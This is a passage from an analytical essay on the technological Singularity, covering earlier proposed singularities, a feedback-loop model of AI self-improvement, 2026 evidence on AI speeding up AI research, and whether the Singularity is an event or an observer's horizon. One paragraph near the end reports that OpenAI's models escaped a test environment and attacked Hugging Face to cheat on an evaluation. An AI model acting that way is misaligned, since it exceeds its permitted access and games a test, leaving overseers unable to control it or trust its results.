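In the 1998 discussion that included Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan titled his post "Singularity: been there, done that". He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He described a market economy as an ocean of human minds exchanging thoughts through language, writing and prices. Large structures form in it to do particular jobs. One put people on the Moon and dissolved when nobody would keep paying for it, and another had produced the weapons for the Second World War. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions that rest on far more prior thinking than one person could do.

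Sullivan therefore thought that linking brains directly would transform individual lives but change little above the human level. Training might cost less and cooperation might be more honest, but the process would be the same type that Western companies already use. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had already said that this version of the Singularity happened centuries ago.

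Sullivan has a good case if the baseline is the best single person, but not if it is humanity working together, because companies are part of that baseline and can't exceed it. Choosing the second baseline only to defeat Sullivan's argument would be somewhat ad hoc.

A better reply is that a company thinks with its employees' brains. Sullivan was right that companies modify themselves by hiring more people, training them and reorganising them, but they have not been able to give the next generation of employees better brains. The organisation improves while its parts stay much the same, so the fourth step of the argument is at most half true of companies. An AI company might be able to improve both the organisation and its parts.

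Sullivan's argument shows that superhuman achievements don't require a superhuman individual. Anyone who thinks the Singularity matters because it would produce things too complex for one person to grasp has to accept that such things already exist and that the Singularity would produce more of them.

### The industrial revolution

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the Singularity has already happened, is called the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. He lists what people expect from the Singularity and says that each has already occurred. Technology grew exponentially, and nobody could foresee where it would lead. Human life changed so much that people became disoriented. Railways and telegraphs (to supply examples) removed old limits of distance and time, and people became dependent on machines. Markets and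 bureaucracies, which are vast inhuman systems for processing information, appeared and kept expanding.

Most of the list is convincing, and the nineteenth century seems to count on the acceleration or horizon reading. But only the last item resembles a new mind, and Shalizi added that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The industrial revolution therefore doesn't meet the threshold definition, by Shalizi's own description.

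The dates are also uncertain. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reprinted Shalizi's post, divides the change into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010. Most of DeLong's second stage comes after Shalizi's end date.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, gives a different reason for denying that there has been an earlier singularity in the strict sense, which is that past upheavals eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. This is less persuasive than the reply from Shalizi's own words. Nobody in 1840 could have known that factory laws and pensions would come. Superhuman AI might also turn out to be governable, and it would be odd to conclude from this that no superhuman AI had existed.

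### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also thinks there have been earlier singularities, and his evidence is economic. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as a series of *growth modes*. Within a mode, output doubles at a steady interval. Very rarely, some faster-growing activity becomes so large that the whole economy speeds up to match it. The revision of May 2000 gives these figures, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison:

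| What grew | When the mode began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson combined the outputs of two modes, *x* and *y*, using the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the outputs add up. If *a* is large, the faster mode takes over almost at once, and if *a* is near zero, it takes over very slowly. The best-fitting value of *a* for farming was 2.4, a sharp change, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, so the industrial mode, usually dated to the eighteenth century, comes to dominate only in 2020.

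Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth by as much as one of the earlier modes had. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He suggested that such a change might come within a century.

His forecasts varied a good deal. In the announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), dated 5 June, he estimated that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years and that the change might come within about 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), a paper from the same month, put the switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away. It used another theory, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment until returns become high enough. In the abstract of the version completed in December, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests"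 a new mode.

In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson called the farming and industrial transitions singularities. He estimated that they sped up growth 250 and 60 times, and expected an economy that doubles every 15 years to start doubling every week to month. The arithmetic is slightly off, since 15 years divided by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His range fits the 6.3-year estimate better. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the article's opening was too bold. In the opening he expects a change more dramatic than the earlier two, whereas in his last draft he said only that one might follow and might be as dramatic.

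The growth modes are a weak precedent, partly because Hanson relied on only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. A participant in the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, who had also modelled this history, thought the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

The record of economic growth may show one long acceleration rather than separate steps. Open Philanthropy describes an economy that has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output that took 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100 and 40. If growth sped up continuously, there were no earlier singularities to count. However, Hanson's separate growth modes fit the record better than the simplest continuous curve, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. Output on that curve also becomes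 infinite in 2004.

Recent growth doesn't fit Hanson's model very well either. His formula has output doubling about every 12.5 years in 2020, the midpoint of the industrial transition, but according to Open Philanthropy's figures, world output took 19 years to double before 2019.

Even if Hanson's history is right, farming and industry made output grow faster without producing a mind above the human level. The next change in growth might not need one either, so it could happen without a Singularity under the threshold definition. Hanson argued that machines able to do most mental work as well as people would be enough, because factories can make machines much faster than parents can raise and educate children.

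### Trends that are about to peak

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 debate, suspected that people choose whichever trend is exciting at the time. They first watched the population explosion, which for a while followed a hyperbolic curve. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, which also slowed. They then turned to expansion into space, and later to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for the explosion of that one quantity. Chislenko thought it natural that the quantity attracting the most attention would be the one about to peak. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

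Data on world output support the warning. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the shortest doubling of output took 15 years and ended in 1975, and later doublings took 20 years or more. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in the last half-century has fallen very far behind the enormous increases that the long-run record points to. The same organisation's *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that, on Hanson's account, slower growth now doesn't rule out a much faster growth mode later.

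Crossing a threshold is not a trend, so it can't peak in Chislenko's sense. But his warning does apply to choosing intelligence as the quantity that matters, since a generation that builds AI is likely to find intelligence especially important.

The defence is that intelligence helps to produce the other trends. People used it to grow more food, find more energy and build rockets, but rockets did little to increase intelligence. This defence gives a causal mechanism, which Chislenko himself valued more than extrapolating a trend. He also warned that if engineers could model a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed would only give them "a lot of very fast insects".

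### How strong the loop has to be

A feedback loop does not always produce unlimited growth. Suppose researchers make 100 improvements to an AI, and every improvement enables the AI to find *k* more of the same size. The first round has 100 improvements, the second 100*k* and the third 100*k*². If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 100/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
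|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 651 | 995 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1,594 | 116,391 | No limit |

At *k* = 0.9 the loop makes human work ten times as productive and then runs out, while at *k* = 1.1 it never runs out. Yudkowsky's strong claim, which he compared to a nuclear chain reaction, therefore requires *k* to be above 1. The argument for uniqueness includes the claim that the loop will close, but no reason to think that *k* will be above 1.

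The table doesn't include time. If every round takes a year, *k* = 1.1 means growth of 10% a year, which is fast but not overwhelming. In 1998 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which the rounds get shorter. Computers as capable as people take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time, which is now one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. Adding 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on gives four years, at which point their speed becomes infinite.

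Hanson answered that the number of people in the world had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not fallen to match. He also did not expect that having twice as many computer researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the scenario was only an illustration of positive feedback. He thought it was too pessimistic in some ways, because it allowed for faster minds but not better ones.

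Sullivan pointed out that a loop of this kind already existed. Engineers use each chip to design a faster one, and he doubted they could build modern chips without the earlier ones. He expected the loop to tighten as computers took over more of the thinking, but saw no reason for growth to become explosive rather than exponential. If he was right, the Singularity would strengthen an existing loop, with minds in place of chips.

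### Diminishing returns and More's Surge

The model also assumes that *k* stays the same, and Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that it probably wouldn't. People make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet extra years of school eventually add less and less to what they can produce. The Flynn effect didn't accelerate, although people had supposedly become better at finding ways to think. Computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design.

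If *k* starts at 1.5 and falls by 10% after each round, the rounds grow until the fifth, which has about 269 improvements. They then shrink, and the total levels off just below 2,000. The first five rounds alone would look like the start of an explosion.

Hanson's examples don't settle what would happen with AI, because in each the brain doing the work was much the same at the end as at the start. They mostly show what happens when the loop is only partly closed. He also allowed in 2008 that a larger economy can explore more ideas, which works against diminishing returns. The outcome depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and a general law of diminishing returns doesn't determine that.

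Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that AI would eventually reach the human level, but he did not expect a much higher level to follow quickly. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence and that cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make people smarter. A very fast human-like mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

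Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", partly because he thought the rest of the world would slow a superintelligence down. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

More's Surge contains a Singularity under the threshold definition, because he was willing to suppose that a mind far beyond the human level might arrive suddenly. He denied only that it would overturn everything within days or weeks. His argument counts against the acceleration reading and a rapid intelligence explosion. If he is right, a real Singularity might look to most people like a few unusually good decades for the economy.

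### AI's effect on AI research in 2026

People can now study the loop directly, because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data from the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

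Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree or a single research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI.) The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

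The estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR measured tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The case also depends on models that the public has not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that one can argue from public models alone for a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

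In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, saying AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. One reason for the gap is that speeding up one task leaves the others as bottlenecks. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast.

In a July note, METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic could have two explanations. AI might have made coding much faster while each extra piece of code added little, or it might have made coding only somewhat faster while extra code was very useful. In the first case, coding could be at least 23 times as fast but yield only eight times the code, because researchers would move their time to other work.

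In the simple model, METR's main estimate implies a *k* of roughly 0.4. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then 0.8 of every 2 units of progress come from AI. The ends of METR's range give about 0.2 and 0.5. These values are all well below 1, so Anthropic's speed-up is large but not yet a runaway. However, METR did not estimate *k*, and recent improvements may not have had time to produce all their effects. AI's share of the acceleration has also been growing. Each small increase in *k* matters more as *k* approaches 1, since going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the final total by a fifth and going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

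Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, split the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him think the first link was much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the second, because experiments need computing power and a shortage could still hold research back later. He considered an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

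On Hanson's question of diminishing returns, METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. A year is also a short period in which to test for diminishing returns, as the example with a falling *k* shows.

Google DeepMind's evidence suggests a weaker self-improvement loop. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing, and people chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs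 went wrong.

DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a modest one. Taken at face value, the difference is a speed-up of about 30%, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies' results conflict less than the headlines suggest. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Argon model to more computing power and investment.

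A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in improving AI was behind the Gemini models' recent gains (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). DeepMind had released more models since the October report, so things may have changed. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, so his remark is weaker evidence than an index, even one with an inconclusive result.

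Some observers expect the work left to humans to keep limiting progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter pieces of real research than benchmarks imply. Both points are good reasons not to extrapolate from METR's index, but they don't suggest that the loop is absent, since progress can speed up while people still do the hardest part.

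Anthropic, and perhaps Google, therefore seems to have begun using AI to make better AI before anyone has established that an AI exceeds human intelligence overall. This weakens the fourth step of the argument for uniqueness. AI that is worse than people in important ways can already help to make better AI, so the new process can start before technology reaches greater-than-human intelligence and may show no break at that point.

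Creating a mind above the baseline would still have no precedent in human history, because companies think with human brains, and neither farming nor industry produced a mind. It would be the first such event on Earth but probably not the last, since a second laboratory could do the same within months. If *k* were above 1, the first such mind would soon have many greater successors, and people might later find it hard to say why the first one deserved a special name.

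## An event in the world or a limit on what an observer can see

Some contributors to the 1998 debate thought "the Singularity" might describe how the future looks to someone who can't follow it, rather than an event, much as "the horizon" describes how far a sailor can see. Others thought it was an event that would happen whether or not anyone foresaw it.

### The receding horizon

Chislenko preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry, and suggests a position that nobody ever quite reaches. He noted that every prediction is made by an observer who estimates certain quantities for a certain time ahead. Most people had no model of how technology and society were changing, so for them the Singularity had already arrived by 1998, and the future would look about equally confusing however clever the machines became. Research organisations, however,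 might learn to predict the whole system better than anyone before them.

Mike Lorrey went further in the list discussion with Finney and colleagues, calling a singularity "the horizon of any man's vision of the future". Approaching it involves amplifying human intelligence, which lets people imagine more advanced technology, so the horizon moves back as they advance. People at every stage also regard themselves as human and use "superhuman" for whatever improvement comes next. Lorrey thought that, to some other people alive in 1998, internet users already lived beyond the singularity. For the users themselves, it would always lie in the future.

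Lorrey's "never" holds only for people who improve as fast as technology does. Suppose people can understand technology up to twice as advanced as the technology they have mastered, and technology doubles every ten years. Someone who keeps up can always see ten years ahead. If the doubling time shrinks to one year, that person can see only one year ahead but still hasn't reached the horizon. With the ten-year doubling time, someone who stops learning in 2026 reaches the horizon in 2036 and spends the rest of their life beyond it.

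The answer can also depend on what an observer watches. Damien Sullivan imagined people dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities". A novelist could no longer tell stories about them, while an economist might notice only a modest rise in output.

### Earth's Singularity

Hanson had tried to confine the debate to Vinge's own concept, because otherwise the subject would mean different things to different people. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, objected that this made the Singularity sound like something in Vinge's head. He wrote, "For me, the Singularity is a real event that happens to a civilization." He said he was asking about Earth's Singularity, which Vinge had noticed, not invented. Yudkowsky applied the same standard to his own detailed description of how a self-improving AI might develop. If the Singularity came from brain enhancement instead,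 that description would be irrelevant, however reasonable it had seemed.

A week later he retold the debate as a parody of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity reveals itself to each thinker in the terms of his profession. Vinge, a mathematician, announces that the old models break down. Hanson, an economist, expects a rapid but knowable pace, and Yudkowsky exalts intelligence above everything else. Each has only part of the truth.

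The parody assumes that they are all describing the same thing, but they may not be. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune. He then inferred another planet, Vulcan, from irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Several people reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. Calling the Singularity a real event doesn't show that it will turn out to be real, as Neptune did. But Yudkowsky was right about what kind of question it is, because whether a mind above the human level will exist on Earth doesn't depend on how Vinge pictured it.

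Yudkowsky's own account was not wholly objective either. He gave the Singularity four features: unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence, a change in the basic rules, and positive feedback. Unknowability depends on who is trying to know. In an earlier post that day, he wrote that it could be a philosophical argument or "a cognitive fact". As a cognitive fact, it concerns what one mind can work out about another, and it may stop being true if the first mind improves.

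### Vinge's answer

Vinge replied on 19 September and conceded that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity", partly because "horizon" sounded to him like past technological horizons, which the human mind was flexible enough to accommodate. He expected this change to be larger, more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human, though he acknowledged that augmented people might cope with it easily.

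Vinge also thought that "horizon" implies a traveller who stays the same person, and that there may be no such traveller if change is large or fast enough. He compared an embryo of one or four cells with the child it becomes. One could argue that the child is just an enhanced embryo, and it certainly encompasses the embryo, but the change is so large that "horizon" seemed to him the wrong metaphor. He did see one advantage in the metaphor, because it implies ongoing change.

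His other example came from distributed computing, where the processes that make up a system constantly change. If engineers scaled up such a system until some of its processes matched or exceeded a human mind, the idea of a persistent self might stop making sense. Vinge found it hard to see this as "us" simply moving on to better things.

The point about identity is a good reply to Lorrey. His horizon recedes from an observer who survives the journey. If nobody survives it as the same person, there is no one for whom the Singularity always stays in the future. The embryo is a less convincing example, because an embryo makes no predictions and so has no horizon. Identity is also mainly a problem for the routes to the Singularity that change people, not for AI.

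The argument from size supports that definition better, because the gap between a chimpanzee and a human is a difference between two minds and exists whether or not the chimpanzee notices it.

### Horizons and singularities in physics

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge said he used "singularity" by analogy with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. A model can fail because of the thing it describes or because of how it is written down, and a black hole has an example of each.

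Around a black hole that doesn't rotate, one standard measure of the curvature of space and time is

12 × r_s² / r⁶

where *r* measures distance from the centre and *r*_s is the radius of the *event horizon*, the boundary from inside which not even light can escape. As *r* approaches zero, the curvature grows without limit. This is a *curvature singularity*. The measure has the same value in every system of coordinates, so all observers agree about where it blows up, and general relativity fails there for everybody.

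At the horizon, *r* equals *r*_s and the curvature is 12/*r*_s⁴, which is finite. The usual formula for distances near a black hole breaks down at this radius because it involves dividing by 1 − *r*_s/*r*, which is zero there. This breakdown comes from the choice of coordinates and disappears with a better choice, although physicists long took it for a real singularity. Similarly, the North Pole has no definite longitude but is otherwise an ordinary place.

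According to general relativity, travellers who fell into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would notice nothing special as they crossed its horizon. The pull on their feet would exceed the pull on their heads by about one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, though this difference would grow as they fell further and eventually tear them apart.

Popular accounts often confuse a black hole's event horizon with the singularity at its centre. *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers to common questions about AI, attributed the phrase "event horizon" to Vinge's 1993 essay, and readers objected. One pointed out that the essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. Another noted that physics can predict what happens at the horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity. In his 1983 piece, Vinge chose the centre of a black hole for his comparison. But he wanted an image of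 something impenetrable, and the horizon hides the centre from view.

Some horizons depend on the observer. If a spaceship accelerates forever at a rate that feels like Earth's gravity, light from more than about one light year behind it will never catch up. The crew have a horizon behind them, while someone floating nearby has none. If the crew switch off the engines, the horizon disappears. A black hole's event horizon, by contrast, is the same for everyone who stays outside, although those who fall in can see what lies beyond it.

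A horizon can also exist without a singularity, as the one behind the spaceship does. Naked singularities, which have no horizon and would be visible from outside, are possible in theory, but astronomers have never found one.

### Relative to an observer, relative to a species, and vague

A statement is relative to an observer if it can be true for one observer and false for another at the same moment. It is relative to a species if it uses that species as a standard of measurement, and vague if it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. People sometimes call the Singularity subjective because "greater than human" refers to humans, or because nobody could say exactly when it happened. The first reason shows that the definition is relative to a species, and the second suggests that it is vague, but neither shows that it is relative to an observer.

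| Statement | Can it be true for one observer and false for another? | Does it use a human standard? | Does it have many borderline cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship is beyond the horizon | Yes | No | No |
| This water is hotter than the human body | No | Yes | No |
| This peak is a mountain | No | No | Yes |
| The future is too strange to predict | Yes | Only if the observer is human | Yes |
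| A mind of greater than human intelligence exists | No | Yes | Yes |

Any creature with a thermometer could check whether water is hotter than the human body. Likewise, Everest is a mountain regardless of who observes it, even though nobody can say at exactly what height a hill becomes a mountain.

The threshold definition also depends on a choice of baseline, which could be called arbitrary, but people who agree on a baseline will all get the same answer. The horizon reading usually leaves the observer unspecified, like the "we" in "we can't see what comes next". A speaker could specify one, such as a well-informed person of 1993 with no enhancements. The horizon reading would then have an objective answer, but it would describe how much that person can foresee.

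The threshold remains vague even with an agreed baseline, because reasonable people weigh abilities differently. Under *supervaluation*, a standard way philosophers handle vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, definitely false if false on every one, and otherwise borderline. A machine that beats the baseline on every reasonable weighting is therefore definitely more intelligent than humans, and one that beats it on only some is a borderline case.

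If a machine improves slightly every day, and is definitely below the human level in 2030 and definitely above it in 2040, then the Singularity happened during that decade, even if there was no particular day on which it happened. Latin turned into French in the same way. But the threshold definition gives an objective answer only for machines on which all reasonable measures agree. If every machine ever built were ahead of humans on some measures and behind on others, there would never be a definite answer to whether the Singularity had happened.

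### A secret mind and a bewildering world

Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that is definitely above the human level and keeps it secretly in a sealed basement to work on pure mathematics. Outside, the economy grows as before, and forecasters are as accurate as usual. When the laboratory opens its archives thirty years later, historians will surely date the technological creation of a greater-than-human mind to when the machine was built, not to when the public found out. In this case, the event happens without the experience that the horizon reading describes.

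Vinge suggested that people might create a superhuman intelligence without recognising it as an intelligence, and might take it for another force of nature. In his list of possible outcomes for planning, he grouped a Singularity that never happens with one that nobody can recognise. That makes sense for a planner, who would have nothing to respond to in either case, but under the threshold definition the Singularity has happened in the second case and not in the first.

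Suppose that no machine ever reaches the human level, but within ten years chemists make almost every material nearly free, a new virus empties the cities, and most governments collapse. Experts can't foresee even the next month, and people might well say that all the old rules had gone. These events would satisfy the horizon reading, but nobody would have created a superhuman mind. Something similar has already happened to isolated peoples when ships arrived from industrial countries. Their expectations failed almost completely, even though the crews were ordinary humans.

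So either the event or the observer's limit can occur without the other, like a singularity and a horizon in physics. If the word "Singularity" applied only when both occur, the secret machine would become one on the day someone leaked the news, even though the machine had not changed.

### How much anyone could predict

The horizon reading also assumes that the future after the event would be unpredictable, which several of the 1998 commentators doubted. Bostrom, who had listed Unpredictability as one of three separate claims, pointed out that it is a strong claim, because it means that people cannot know about the world after the Singularity, not just that they know little about it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions.

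Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its goals, so people who knew those goals would have a rough idea of where the world was heading. People could also influence the goals, since they would be building the machine. This works only if the builders give the machine the goals they intend, and Bostrom granted that a serious mistake could prevent that. Engineers still have no method that guarantees the machine will have the intended goals. Bostrom added that even if people knew the goals, it might be hard to work out what the resulting world would contain or what living in it would feel like.

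Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The future is unpredictable in the strong sense only if people have no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another.

Nielsen also expected the laws of physics and mathematics to limit any AI. Relativity gives good reason to think that no machine will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only elementary facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. But a person in 1900 who knew that nothing travels faster than light would not have foreseen the welfare state. Nielsen admitted that these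 limits are not the most interesting things to know, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future societies.

Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged the popular comparison of people facing superhuman intelligence to insects facing humans. An insect doesn't understand human society, but it probably doesn't understand anything else either. It has a built-in model of the parts of the world that matter to it. A butterfly, for example, avoids large animals, which works reasonably well against people with nets. Fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans. People might likewise predict the simpler aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

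This is only partly reassuring, because an insect can be right about people nearly all the time and still die from the one thing it gets wrong. Moths circle electric lamps until they are exhausted, and a cockroach's model of the world doesn't include poisoned bait.

Hanson thought the future was uncertain in the usual way, and that superhuman minds might make it somewhat more uncertain but not unknowable. People had learned a lot about quantum computers after just a few years of serious work, so he saw little reason to doubt that they could learn the concepts needed to understand new kinds of mind. His main complaint was practical. Calling the future "unknowable" had kept many capable people from thinking about it, and some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans, noting that Vinge himself liked to imagine what things would be like after the Singularity.

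Vinge replied that speculation was fun and, if the change came slowly, a matter of life and death. His intuition was still that the strong claim was true, but he had no decisive argument for it. He was more confident of his milder claim that progress would become less understandable. He had also come to take seriously the possibility of a superhuman whose conscious part is no deeper than a person's, but whose "intuition" draws on vast amounts of information. People might find such a creature fairly easy to imagine.

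Chess shows how both sides can be partly right. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves, since anyone who could do so reliably could play just as well. But the beginner can be very confident that the program will win. The horizon of prediction therefore depends on both the observer and what the observer is trying to predict.

### Declarations that the Singularity has begun

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence he described humanity as close to building superintelligence, so he didn't mean that it already existed. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is one smooth curve.

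This is true of an exponential curve at every point. If something doubles every year, then in any year it will be 1,024 times greater ten years later and was about a thousandth of its current size ten years earlier. A person looking at such a curve in 1950 would have had the same view as Altman in 2025. So the steepness ahead is relative to the observer, like Lorrey's horizon, and can't show that anything special began in 2025. Lorrey and Altman started from nearly the same picture, but Lorrey concluded that nobody ever reaches the Singularity, and Altman concluded that everyone is going through it.

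"Event horizon" might also mean a point of no return, its literal meaning in physics. Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, though his essay claimed only a "larval version" of that. In January 2026, Elon Musk was more explicit, saying that "we have entered" the singularity and comparing it to an event horizon as a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). Yet according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026), he said in Davos the same month that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest, which implies that nobody had built it yet.

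The claim that humanity has passed a point of no return concerns what people can still undo. That doesn't depend on who is looking, so the claim doesn't belong to the horizon reading, despite the metaphor. But it may be impossible to check at the time. A black hole's event horizon depends on which light will ever escape, and therefore partly on what falls in later, so no measurement on the spot can reveal it. Bostrom drew this comparison in 2026, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him saying that to someone gliding over the horizon "everything still seems the same as before". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the claim that humanity has passed such a point, writing in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people can still shut AI off if they want to.

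Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July 2026, and Altman said much the same on a podcast three days later. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked the analyst Brian Jackson whether the incident proved that the singularity had arrived. Jackson thought it did not, because a real singularity would also involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, while these models were pursuing a task people had given them. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman, arguing that AI had already "slipped from our control".

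Barrat and Jackson were arguing about control, which is separate from the threshold. A simple computer worm can escape and spread worldwide, while a superhuman machine might stay where its owners put it. Musk also pointed to mathematical problems that AI had solved, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. This evidence is more relevant because it bears on how AI's abilities compare with people's. But Live Science defines the singularity as the point beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance, and solving an old problem is weak evidence of that.

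Others used the intelligence explosion as their standard. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached. Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Hassabis placed humanity in the foothills in May but called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal, so for him the event was still to come. Altman has not been consistent. According to Vice's *What Is ‘The Singularity’ and Should You Be Afraid?*, he put humanity on the "eve of the singularity" in another interview.

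Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", so he tested their claim against several definitions. He thought it failed under the horizon definition, because people could still see into the future, and that it also failed under Good's standard for an ultraintelligent machine. AI has improved since he wrote, but Good's standard is very strict. If the baseline is the average adult instead, AI in December 2026 is closer to a borderline case.

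## Restating the definition for species other than humans

Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, define the Singularity as the point at which computers overtake the human brain. They also suggest that older civilisations elsewhere may have passed "their Singularity" long ago. They presumably mean that the aliens' computers overtook the aliens themselves, since the literal definition would compare those computers with the human brain, which may not have existed yet.

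The word "human" makes the definition hard to apply to other species because it names only one. On Earth this causes no difficulty, because humans are both the likely makers of the new mind and the standard for judging it. Elsewhere, another species could make the new mind, but humans would still be the standard. Similarly, "over eighteen" is a reasonable definition of an adult for people but not for dogs, few of which live that long.

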